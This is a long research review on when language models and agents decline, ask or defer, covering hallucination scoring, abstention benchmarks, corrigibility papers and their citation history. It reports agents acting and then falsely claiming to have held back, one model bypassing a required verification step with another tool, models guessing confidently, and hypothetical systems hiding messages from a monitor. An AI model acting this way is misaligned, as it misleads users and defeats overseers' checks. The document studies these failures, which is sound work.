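A language model can decline a question by writing "I don't know", so it needs no separate reject option. Its developers don't set a threshold for declining the way a hospital or a post office would. Whether it declines depends largely on what its training rewarded.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual rewards favour guessing. They defined a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

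### Why guessing pays

Developers first train a model to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the text they learned from.

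Later training could teach the model to decline, but developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. By Chow's rule, the threshold is zero when an error is penalized no more than a rejection, so the best policy is never to decline.

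Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining. The other, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer with factual errors could receive 5 or 6 points, while "I don't know" might receive only 3 or 4. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that such tests encourage guessing, though they don't directly cause hallucinations.

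### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a penalty in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t.

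| Required confidence t | Penalty for an error | Average score if p = 0.6 | Average score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

This is Chow's threshold. If we treat the point for a correct answer as a cost of −1, the reject cost is 0 and the error cost is t/(1 − t), and Chow's formula gives a threshold of exactly t. (The t in his 1970 paper is one minus this t.)

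The 2025 paper doesn't cite Chow. It mentions earlier hallucination research and school examinations that deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and his co-authors published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It cites Chow's 1970 paper for the "classic approach" of penalising errors and calls this kind of scoring an established idea. It also corrects the penalty for a t of 0.75 to 3, which the earlier version had misprinted as 2.

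They proposed telling the model the penalty for wrong answers and adding that penalty to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Chow's engineer built the threshold into a circuit, whereas a language model has to read the penalty and adjust how readily it answers.

### Four models and 4,326 questions

To show how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The percentages of wrong answers below come from subtracting their published scores.

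| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The check is worthwhile for that model if a wrong answer loses at least a quarter of a point. The developers' standard settings differed, so the table is better for judging the check than for ranking the models.

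The models did respond to a stated penalty. Without the check, and with a point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 5 points per 100 questions when the question left out the penalty and 18 when it included the scoring rules. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 43 to 46.

The models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of their answers were right, although the instructions told them to answer only when more than 75 percent confident. Telling a model the threshold is therefore not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right, as an overconfident classifier does.

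### What counts as a hallucination rate

Results from two smaller OpenAI models show how much the choice of measure matters. Kalai and colleagues asked both models the SimpleQA questions without mentioning any penalty. The last two rows are calculated from their results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 56.5% | 78.9% |
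| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

Any of the three error figures could reasonably be called a hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. The last row shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't produce the right answer, which can be high even for a model that makes few mistakes. A model with 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones would have a rate of 100 percent, while one with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 declined would have a rate of 25 percent, despite making ten times as many errors.

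GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini in the first test because it declined to answer more often. Under instructions that errors had no penalty and that the model should give its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. It must then rely on the developer's general rules, which may not give a number. According to the *Nature* article, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, "no answer" could be worth 0.05 or 0.95, and Chow's threshold would be the same number. The ranking would therefore allow one model to guess whenever it had a 6 percent chance of being right and another to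 decline even at 94 percent.

### Declining, asking and refusing

A model may have a good reason not to answer even when it knows the subject well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They leave such cases out of their 2025 analysis because nobody can tell from the question and answer alone that anything went wrong.

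Tests often combine three behaviours that have different causes:

- Declining for lack of knowledge. The question is clear, but the model doesn't have the answer. A search or a better-informed person might supply it.
- Asking about an unclear instruction. The model could do the task if the user said which of several things they meant.
- Refusing a harmful request. The model may understand the request perfectly and be able to carry it out, but its developer's rules forbid it.

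Chow's theory best fits declining to answer because of uncertainty. Asking for clarification resembles ambiguity rejection, except that the user can know something that isn't in the input, whereas a postal clerk reading a rejected address sees only what the machine saw. Refusing a harmful request has little to do with either, since greater confidence would not make the request acceptable. A single "abstention rate" that covers all three could rise because a model acknowledged gaps in its knowledge more often, or because it began refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

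### Unanswerable questions and training to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about events after the model's training, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user whose dog needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark mostly leaves out safety refusals.

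The study covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model held back from a definite answer. A model could do this by saying "I don't know", pointing out missing information or asking for it. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 did hardly better than the smallest. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

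Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models from which they were made. More surprisingly, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training covers most thoroughly. For these subjects, the researchers had made questions unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them abstain even less.

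This fits the argument about scoring, because training for reasoning usually rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, a series of models, support the argument more directly. The developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct reduced abstention. One series and two reasoning models are too few to show that all such training has this effect, and the tests are too old to show how the models of late 2026 behave.

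The reasoning models' notes sometimes included doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem could be solved, but failed to abstain when it couldn't. In pattern recognition terms, these models had at least a rough estimate of their chance of error and answered anyway, so better estimates alone wouldn't correct the problem.

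### An ambiguous question or a gap in knowledge

AbstentionBench tests whether a model abstains, but not whether it does so for the right reason. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) introduces UA-Bench, which tests both. UA-Bench separates "data uncertainty", where the question is ambiguous or incomplete, from "model uncertainty", where the question has an answer but the model lacks the knowledge or ability to find it.

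For questions that depend on knowledge, UA-Bench takes its unanswerable examples from the SelfAware collection and its answerable ones from GAIA and MuSiQue, two collections of hard questions that normally require searching or reading documents. The model receives only the question, without a search tool or documents, so it will often lack the facts it needs. "I don't know" is therefore a reasonable response to many questions of both kinds, but a good model should also distinguish the answerable questions, where a search would help, from the unanswerable ones.

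A threshold on confidence can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a missing fact, because both may leave the best answer with a probability of 0.4. A weakness of the design is that the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different collections, so a model might learn to tell them apart by their style, as the network in the tank story told photographs apart by the weather.

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) treats abstaining as a poor response if the model could resolve its doubt. Its benchmark contains 650 cases: 250 in which a necessary document is missing, 250 in which the question is ambiguous and 150 that are beyond the model's ability. The model has to identify the cause of its uncertainty and choose a suitable remedy. The researchers checked some of the ambiguous questions by giving each to a model with and without a clarification. They counted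 a question as ambiguous if the model failed without the clarification and succeeded with it. This is a useful test of whether asking is worthwhile, because a clarifying question helps only if the reply can change the result.

### Agents that should have stopped

A chatbot's worst mistake on these benchmarks is a wrong answer. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as email or a booking system, can also take irreversible actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one detail. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved policy document. In the version where it should stop, the document is labelled 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

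An agent passes a pair only if it does the task it should do and stops at the one it shouldn't. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25 percent. The pairs also prevent an agent from recognising the problem tasks by their general style. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94 to be well designed.

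Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available by May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5 percent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent, while the average was 45.7 percent. The models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done but stopped at only 59.1 percent of those they shouldn't have.

Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5 percent of the proper tasks and stopped at 65.4 percent of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5 percent and stopped at 79.0 percent. Claude was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting. Which of the two a user should prefer depends, as in Chow's formula, on how bad a wrong action is compared with a needless interruption. Successive Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse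 at stopping.

The type of problem affected pass rates more than when the agent could discover it. The models passed 67 percent of pairs in which the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28 percent of those with conflicting evidence. An agent can't complete a task without a necessary tool, but it can ignore a conflict between two records and produce something that looks finished.

Liu and colleagues also compared what each agent did with what it told the user. They found four outcomes across all runs in which the agent should have stopped.

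| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user, or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without making this clear | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In the rarest and most dangerous cases, the agent detected the problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

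Under Chow's rule, a system should decline more often when errors do more harm, but the tested agents did not. They declined or asked in 63 percent of runs on tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62 percent on tasks that only required a report. The comparison is rough, because a false report can sometimes do more harm than an unwanted email.

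In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged only during the task, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output. This suggests that a separate check on each action could prevent some of these failures. Liu and colleagues describe such a check, proposed by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, which blocks an action if the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. Depending on the problem, the agent then asks the user, verifies the fact or hands the task to a person.

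### Which behaviour bears on corrigibility

Asking about an unclear instruction is the closest of the three behaviours to corrigibility, because the agent leaves a decision to the person who gave the instruction. Asking corresponds to the robot's choice to wait in the off-switch game. AgentAbstain can't measure asking separately, because it gives the same score to an agent that refuses and an agent that asks a sensible question.

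Declining for lack of knowledge is much weaker evidence of corrigibility. A model that admits it doesn't know a birthday is not giving anyone control over what it does next. Refusing a harmful request can even conflict with corrigibility, because the model follows a rule or its own judgement against the wishes of the person instructing it. That is desirable when a stranger asks for help with a crime. But corrigibility is meant to exclude the same readiness to override an instruction when a developer wants to retrain a model and the model judges this harmful.

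Two of the rarer failures in AgentAbstain bear on corrigibility more directly than the overall scores do. In one, an agent carries out an action but reports that it held back. The user then has no reason to reverse the action, whether the false report was a mistake or a deception. The other occurred in a run where Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to preserve such safety measures, or at least to report when they fail.

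None of AgentAbstain's eight kinds of scenario involves an order to stop, so even an agent with a perfect score might ignore one.

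## Reference lists: who cited the older work and which ideas were carried over

Postal engineers, medical researchers and designers of corrigible agents have all asked when a machine should hand over a decision. Their reference lists give some evidence of whether they knew of each other's answers. The comparison below covers six safety papers from 2015 to 2024 and six papers from other fields. Two of the safety papers are research agendas from 2016. Taylor and colleagues set out eight topics for MIRI, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems they considered ready for experiments.

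This small, hand-picked sample can't show how common such citations are in AI safety as a whole. A missing citation also doesn't prove ignorance of the older work.

### Who cites whom

| Paper | Cites Chow? | Other relevant work cited |
|---|---|---|
| *AI safety* | | |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | No | Indifference to shutdown |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | No | Corrigibility |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No | KWIK, unanimous prediction, the off-switch game |
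| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | No | KWIK, unanimous prediction, corrigibility |
| Cohen and Hutter, 2020 | No | Earlier agents that ask for help |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | No | Earlier agents that ask for help, active learning |
| *Other fields* | | |
| Li and colleagues (KWIK), 2008 | No | Other learners that can decline |
| El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010 | Yes, both papers | Version spaces |
| Khani and colleagues (unanimous prediction), 2016 | Yes, the 1970 paper | Version spaces |
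| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | Yes | Learning to defer |
| Hendrickx and colleagues (survey), 2021 | Yes | Rejection research from 1958 onwards |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | No, but the 2026 version does | Exams that deduct marks for errors |

None of the six safety papers cites Chow, while four of the six others do. None of the safety papers cites selective classification either. Learning to defer got its name only in 2018, so only the two most recent safety papers could have cited it under that name, and neither does. (For those two, the comparison covers the body of the paper but not the appendices.)

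Links between the literatures on the reject option and AI safety are missing in both directions. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues link rejection to four neighbouring research areas, none of which is AI safety.

The safety researchers cited old work, but from other fields. Soares and colleagues list only eight references, mostly on rational agents and the dangers of advanced AI. The oldest is the 1944 book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory of expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list thirteen, including a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing discussed turning off a machine's power "at strategic moments". They also cite economists who studied how a company can get its employees to act in its interest. Here the human corresponds to the company and the robot to the employee.

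They compare their main result to the theorem on the value of information but give no source for the theorem. It belongs to decision theory, where Chow also started, so a reference might have led readers towards the older work.

Cohen and Hutter cite a 1933 source for the random sampling method behind their rule for when to ask for help. They also cite several algorithms that ask for help when uncertain, the earliest from 1997. Plaut and colleagues come closest to the literature on novelty rejection. They note that their test for unfamiliar situations could use existing detectors of unusual inputs, and cite a 2024 paper on such methods.

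### One paper away from Chow

Both 2016 agendas cite Khani and colleagues' paper on unanimous prediction, which cites Chow's 1970 paper. Cohen and Hutter cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so two papers separate them from Chow. Plaut and colleagues cite Cohen and Hutter, which puts them one paper further away. A reader who followed the citation to KWIK instead would not have found Chow.

The two agendas use the borrowed work very differently. Taylor and colleagues explain KWIK at length. They use it as a model for detecting ambiguity and as a precedent for the kind of guarantee they want, in which a system eventually makes no significant mistakes. They cite unanimous prediction only to warn that such methods need a correct hypothesis among those they consider.

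In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues cite KWIK by number in two places, once in a list of potentially relevant research and once in a discussion of models that remain correct when the inputs change. They never name it or describe a learner that outputs "I don't know". They cite unanimous prediction as a way to find out which part of a complex answer a system is unsure about, so that the system can choose what to ask. Unlike the MIRI agenda, the paper doesn't explain the agreement rule.

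The details of the references suggest that neither group copied its entries from the other:

- For KWIK, Taylor and colleagues cite the 2008 conference paper, and Amodei and colleagues cite a journal version from 2011.
- For conformal prediction, the MIRI agenda has a 2005 book, while the other has a 2008 tutorial.
- For unanimous prediction, the MIRI agenda leaves out the third author, Percy Liang. The other agenda names all three authors but garbles the title, which appears as "Unanimous Prediction for 100Learning Semantic Parsers".

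These differences are only weak evidence against borrowing, because someone may hear about a paper from a colleague and then look up the reference independently.

### The people behind the two agendas

The acknowledgements show that the two groups were in close contact. Taylor and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, with "seeding many of the initial ideas" for their research topics, and they thank Jacob Steinhardt for valuable conversations. All four are among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues in turn thank Jessica Taylor, first author on the MIRI agenda, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the off-switch paper.

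Neither group says who suggested KWIK or unanimous prediction. The MIRI agenda names Christiano as a strong influence on two topics, but detecting ambiguity is not one of them, and MIRI researchers had already named that problem in 2014. But Christiano was thinking about related questions. In their section on ambiguity, Taylor and colleagues cite his January 2016 essay on active learning, which discusses a system that assigns probabilities to the answers to all possible questions instead of comparing separate hypotheses.

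Steinhardt is the most likely link between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work on unanimous prediction. He was at Stanford and wrote a paper in 2016 with Liang, one of the three people who wrote the unanimous prediction work. That work appeared as a preprint in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*, which already cites it as a conference paper, so the safety authors probably heard about it from someone close to the project. This evidence is circumstantial, and one of Steinhardt's co-authors on the safety paper could also have known Liang's work.

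Personal links also connected the research on ambiguity to the research on corrigibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote both the MIRI agenda and the 2015 corrigibility paper, and Taylor and colleagues thank two of his co-authors on that paper, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong. So at least one author of the corrigibility paper knew about KWIK by 2016.

MIRI's 2014 and 2016 agendas treated ambiguity and corrigibility as separate problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the 2014 agenda put ambiguity under "value specification", or telling a system what people want, and corrigibility under "error tolerance", or limiting the damage if they get this wrong. In the 2016 agenda, ambiguity is the first topic and the shutdown problem comes under the eighth. A reject option deals with both problems, since a machine that refers a doubtful case to a person also limits the damage from its mistakes.

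### Learning theory as the route into AI safety

In this sample, the idea of declining to answer came into AI safety from learning theory, through KWIK and unanimous prediction. Pattern recognition contributed only indirectly, through the unanimous prediction paper's citation of Chow.

The other safety papers have different origins. Corrigibility came from arguments about why a rational agent would resist being changed, and the off-switch game was a response to that work. The mentor papers continued earlier reinforcement learning research on agents that ask for help when uncertain.

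Two later papers, one by Cohen and Hutter and the other by Plaut and colleagues, describe agents that recognise when they have too little experience and consult someone, which is what the MIRI agenda had asked for. Neither paper discusses KWIK or unanimous prediction, so the earlier link to KWIK was lost. Cohen and Hutter thank Jan Leike, whom Taylor and colleagues had also thanked four years earlier, so personal contact doesn't seem to have been enough to pass the references on.

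KWIK would have been particularly relevant to Plaut and colleagues, who write that they know of no active learning results that account for irreversible costs. Taylor and colleagues had described KWIK as a variant of active learning, and its ban on inaccurate answers matters most when a single mistake would be irreparable.

### Which older ideas the safety papers contain

A paper may contain an older idea without citing its source, so the next table records which ideas each paper contains. It also adds Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs* paper from 2026. Some entries are matters of judgement.

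| Paper | Price for asking | Errors against questions | Human's error | Human's capacity | Ambiguity or novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | No | No | Only in setting the goal | No | Neither |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | No | Usefulness against deference | Yes | No | Ambiguity |
| Taylor and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Total questions only | Both |
| Amodei and colleagues | As a budget | No | Partly | Yes | Mainly novelty |
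| Cohen and Hutter | No | No | Yes | Long-run rate only | Novelty |
| Plaut and colleagues | No | As limits on both | Yes | Long-run rate only | Novelty |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | No | As limits on both | Yes | Total overrides only | Novelty |

None of the seven papers assigns a penalty to asking a question and uses it to work out when the machine should ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a more complex version of their game could instead penalize the robot for disabling its off switch. That would make deferring to a person more attractive, but it would not account for the time the person spends answering.

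Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on making sure it can still be shut down. They don't answer the question, but they warn against ensuring this "at all costs", because the agent might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking its shutdown mechanism.

Amodei and colleagues come closest to Chow's idea. They describe a cleaning robot whose real goal is to satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the office, which nobody has time to do after every cleaning. The robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of an inspection fairly well, and later that looking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is still useful. The robot then has several sources of advice that require different amounts of effort, much as the US Postal Service had a slower computer between its fast reader and its clerks. Amodei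 and colleagues want the robot to use its requests sparingly, but they give no rule for when a check is worth the extra effort.

None of these papers has an exact counterpart to Chow's curve of error rate against reject rate. The closest plot in the off-switch paper shows the robot's usefulness against its incentive to defer.

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues provides what is needed to draw such a curve. One setting determines both how often the agent asks and how different a situation must be to count as unfamiliar, and their theorem limits the extra risk and the number of questions for each value of this setting. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation and the agent runs for a million rounds. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, one value of the setting limits questions to about 11 percent of rounds and the extra risk of catastrophe to 1 percent. A value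 ten times as strict limits them to about 42 percent and 0.01 percent.

A designer who set a penalty for each question could choose between these two options. The stricter setting adds about 306,000 questions and reduces the risk by 0.99 percentage points. If the limits were the actual rates, the stricter setting would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were at least as bad as answering about 31 million questions. Plaut and colleagues instead choose the setting so that both the risk and the rate of asking approach zero as runs get longer. This proves that an agent can become both safe and independent, but it doesn't determine how many questions a particular hospital or power station should be prepared to answer.

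Amodei and colleagues take up another part of Chow's 1970 paper, apparently without knowing it. They want to estimate how often a model is wrong on new data when nobody has labelled the correct answers, and they credit this problem to a 2010 paper by Pinar Donmez and co-authors. Chow had already suggested a way to do this using only a machine's reject rates.

Amodei and colleagues had good reason to look beyond Chow's method, which needs accurate probabilities that a model may not have when its inputs are unfamiliar. They were looking for methods that would still work after a very large change in the inputs. If the change made the model useless, the method would only need to report that the model's error rate was high.

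Soares and colleagues assume that programmers may give an agent the wrong goal but don't consider that someone might press the shutdown button by mistake. The other papers allow for human error in various ways.

Cohen and Hutter's rule for when to ask is much like Mozannar and Sontag's rule for learning to defer, also from 2020. Both rules compare the machine with a particular person, but only Cohen and Hutter's agent is deliberately pessimistic about its own plans.

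Amodei and colleagues consider a user whose quick judgement is unreliable. A robot could hide a mess under the rug, and the user might be satisfied until they looked more closely. If the robot's reward depends on occasional thorough inspections, hiding the mess makes the user's quick reaction a worse guide to that reward. Amodei and colleagues argue this could encourage the robot to be open about what it has done.

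Most of the papers that limit an agent's questions limit only the total number or the long-run rate, which does little to ensure that a person can keep up. A mentor may be able to answer 1,000 questions in a year but could not answer that many in an hour. Questions are also likely to come in bursts, because nearly everything is unfamiliar to an agent when it starts work. The US Postal Service had to deal with similar swings in the number of images its plants sent to clerks.

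Amodei and colleagues are the only ones in this group who discuss speed. They point out that an agent learning by trial and error may act too often or too quickly for a person to check every action, so it has to judge for itself which ones are risky enough to refer. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, because a flying robot, for example, can't simply stop. Their example of a safer arrangement is a small drone that experiments only when far above the ground, so that a person has time to take over if something goes wrong.

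**Ambiguity and novelty.** Taylor and colleagues cover both ambiguity and novelty as reasons for declining, but under separate topics and without the terms used in pattern recognition. The tank problem is a case of ambiguity, and "conservative concepts" is closer to novelty. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. It might make an extremely small one, because that is cheaper to make and still fits the concept it has learned.

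They want the system to stay close to typical examples, and they suggest that anomaly detection could help. They also connect the two topics by proposing that the system should classify an object as a screwdriver only if it is unambiguously one. This would work for the tiny screwdriver if at least one hypothesis on the list depended on size. If none did, they would all classify the object as a screwdriver, and nothing would prompt the system to ask.

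### What the safety papers added

The screwdriver example also shows how safety researchers changed the older problem. A postcode reader has no effect on which envelopes arrive, so its designers can estimate from past mail how often strange ones will turn up. A system that searches for the cheapest possible screwdriver may produce strange objects itself. Taylor and colleagues note that the training data often don't represent the cases such a search finds. An error rate measured on ordinary examples may then be far too low, even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

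Soares and colleagues added the machine's own incentives, which Chow's theory did not need to include. The mentor papers added irreversible harm, and two of them also added guarantees against some disasters that nobody has described to the agent in advance.

The person who receives a case may also need help judging it. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that writes novels might copy a published book and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. Even a reviewer much more intelligent than the system could miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

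In their other example, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks that the pictures contain no secret messages. If the first system encrypts a message and hides it in tiny colour variations that would normally be random, the second can't detect it, however intelligent it is, so sending it every doubtful picture would not make the arrangement safer.

Christiano had suggested that a system should produce a report with each action to help a person evaluate the action. If the system wrote a novel, the report could list the books the novel copies from or refers to. Training would reward an informative report even if it revealed plagiarism and so lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues considered this promising, but they did not know what a report should contain if the system could do something wrong that its designers had never thought of.

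## Explanations for the missing citations

None of the six safety papers cites Chow, although their reference lists include works from 1933, 1944 and 1951. The authors may have used different terms, belonged to a different research community, preferred recent work or thought the idea too familiar to need a source. They may also have been working on a different problem, in which case they had no obligation to cite him. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts a different pattern of citations.

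The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the norm in science, because researchers who share a problem and a stock of earlier knowledge tend to reach the same result. He noted that his own theory was an example, since others had reached it before him. Chow's formula fits the theory well because it is so easy to derive. But the theory doesn't explain why people still haven't heard of the first version of a result decades later. Chow's first paper had been in print for 58 years when Soares and colleagues published theirs.

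### Different words for the same thing

Engineers wrote that a machine "rejects" a case, learning theorists that it "abstains", and medical researchers that it "defers". In safety papers, an agent "queries" a mentor or is "corrigible". People often start looking for earlier work with a keyword search, and searching for "corrigible" would not have turned up papers on cheque readers. On this view, the safety authors could have searched carefully and still missed Chow.

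Some authors cite Chow even though they don't use the word "reject". El-Yaniv and Wiener cited him when writing about "selective classification", and Mozannar and Sontag when writing about "deferring", as did Hendrickx and colleagues in their survey of the "reject option". This suggests that vocabulary is not the main obstacle, since if it were, only authors who write "reject" should cite him.

Safety researchers have also found relevant work that used different terms from their own. Taylor and colleagues called their problem "inductive ambiguity identification", yet they found KWIK ("knows what it knows") and explained it at length. Unfamiliar terms probably make researchers less likely to find work by chance, but they matter less when researchers learn of it from a colleague or a reference list.

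### Separate venues and readers

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for what two sets of published papers together imply but nobody has noticed. Some medical papers reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white, tend to have unusually thick blood. Others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two sets of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no earlier paper that combined them to suggest fish oil as a treatment.

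Safety researchers could also have missed Chow because the two fields had separate readers. Authors learn what to cite from colleagues, seminars and referees as well as from searches. A referee who had worked on reading machines would probably have mentioned Chow, but a report that a research institute publishes itself may never reach such a referee. If this explanation is right, papers should cite Chow more often after outside experts have reviewed them.

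A lack of expert review could explain some of the missing citations, but not all of them. Kalai and colleagues cited Chow only in the version of their paper that *Nature* published. A referee may have suggested the reference, though they could also have found it themselves. But Cohen and Hutter presented their paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, and Li and colleagues presented KWIK at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither paper cites Chow, although both conferences are established and have expert referees.

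Papers on language processing have come to cite a narrower range of fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 of these papers. Computer science received 81.8 percent of the citations, linguistics 7.6 percent and psychology 2.6 percent. Their diversity index, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

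These figures are only indirect evidence about Chow. He published in engineering journals on computers and information theory, so a language researcher's citation of him might well have counted toward the computer science total. The index can't measure gaps between groups within the same field, which can be wide.

### Four groups with the same purpose

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found four groups of machine-learning researchers who all said they wanted to catch a classifier's mistakes before they did harm. Each group had its own name for the task and its own way of testing methods:

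- Misclassification detection measured how well a confidence score separated a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.
- Out-of-distribution detection measured whether a method recognised inputs from classes that were absent from the training data.
- Selective classification measured the error rate at different levels of coverage.
- Predictive uncertainty quantification measured whether the classifier's stated probabilities were accurate.

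Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four groups on six main image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. They used ordinary test images, blurred or otherwise damaged ones, and images of unfamiliar varieties of known classes and of new classes. Their main score was the error rate on answered cases, averaged over all levels of coverage.

No method from the literature beat the simplest one across this range. The simplest method rejects an image if the highest probability in the network's output is too low. This is Chow's rule with the network's estimates in place of the true probabilities, and Jaeger and colleagues cite his 1957 paper.

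Some of the differences were large. On ordinary wildlife photographs, the simple method had an average error rate of 6.2 percent, while ConfidNet, a method from misclassification detection, had 14.3 percent. A leading novelty detector did well on images very unlike the training data but badly on milder changes. With a different network, it had an average error rate of 17 percent on wildlife photographs that differed moderately from the training set, compared with 7.1 percent for the simple method.

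The separation had let weak methods look like progress. ConfidNet's inventors had reported that, on their group's usual measure, it beat a rival method that averages many runs of the network with random parts switched off. But that measure ignored the rival's improvement to the classifier's accuracy. When Jaeger and colleagues counted both effects, the rival's average error rate on one standard dataset was 6.7 percent and ConfidNet's was 7.3 percent. Nobody had previously compared ConfidNet with two very similar methods from other groups. Researchers in selective classification had already defined the shared task and proposed a suitable score, but the other three groups did not generally use that score.

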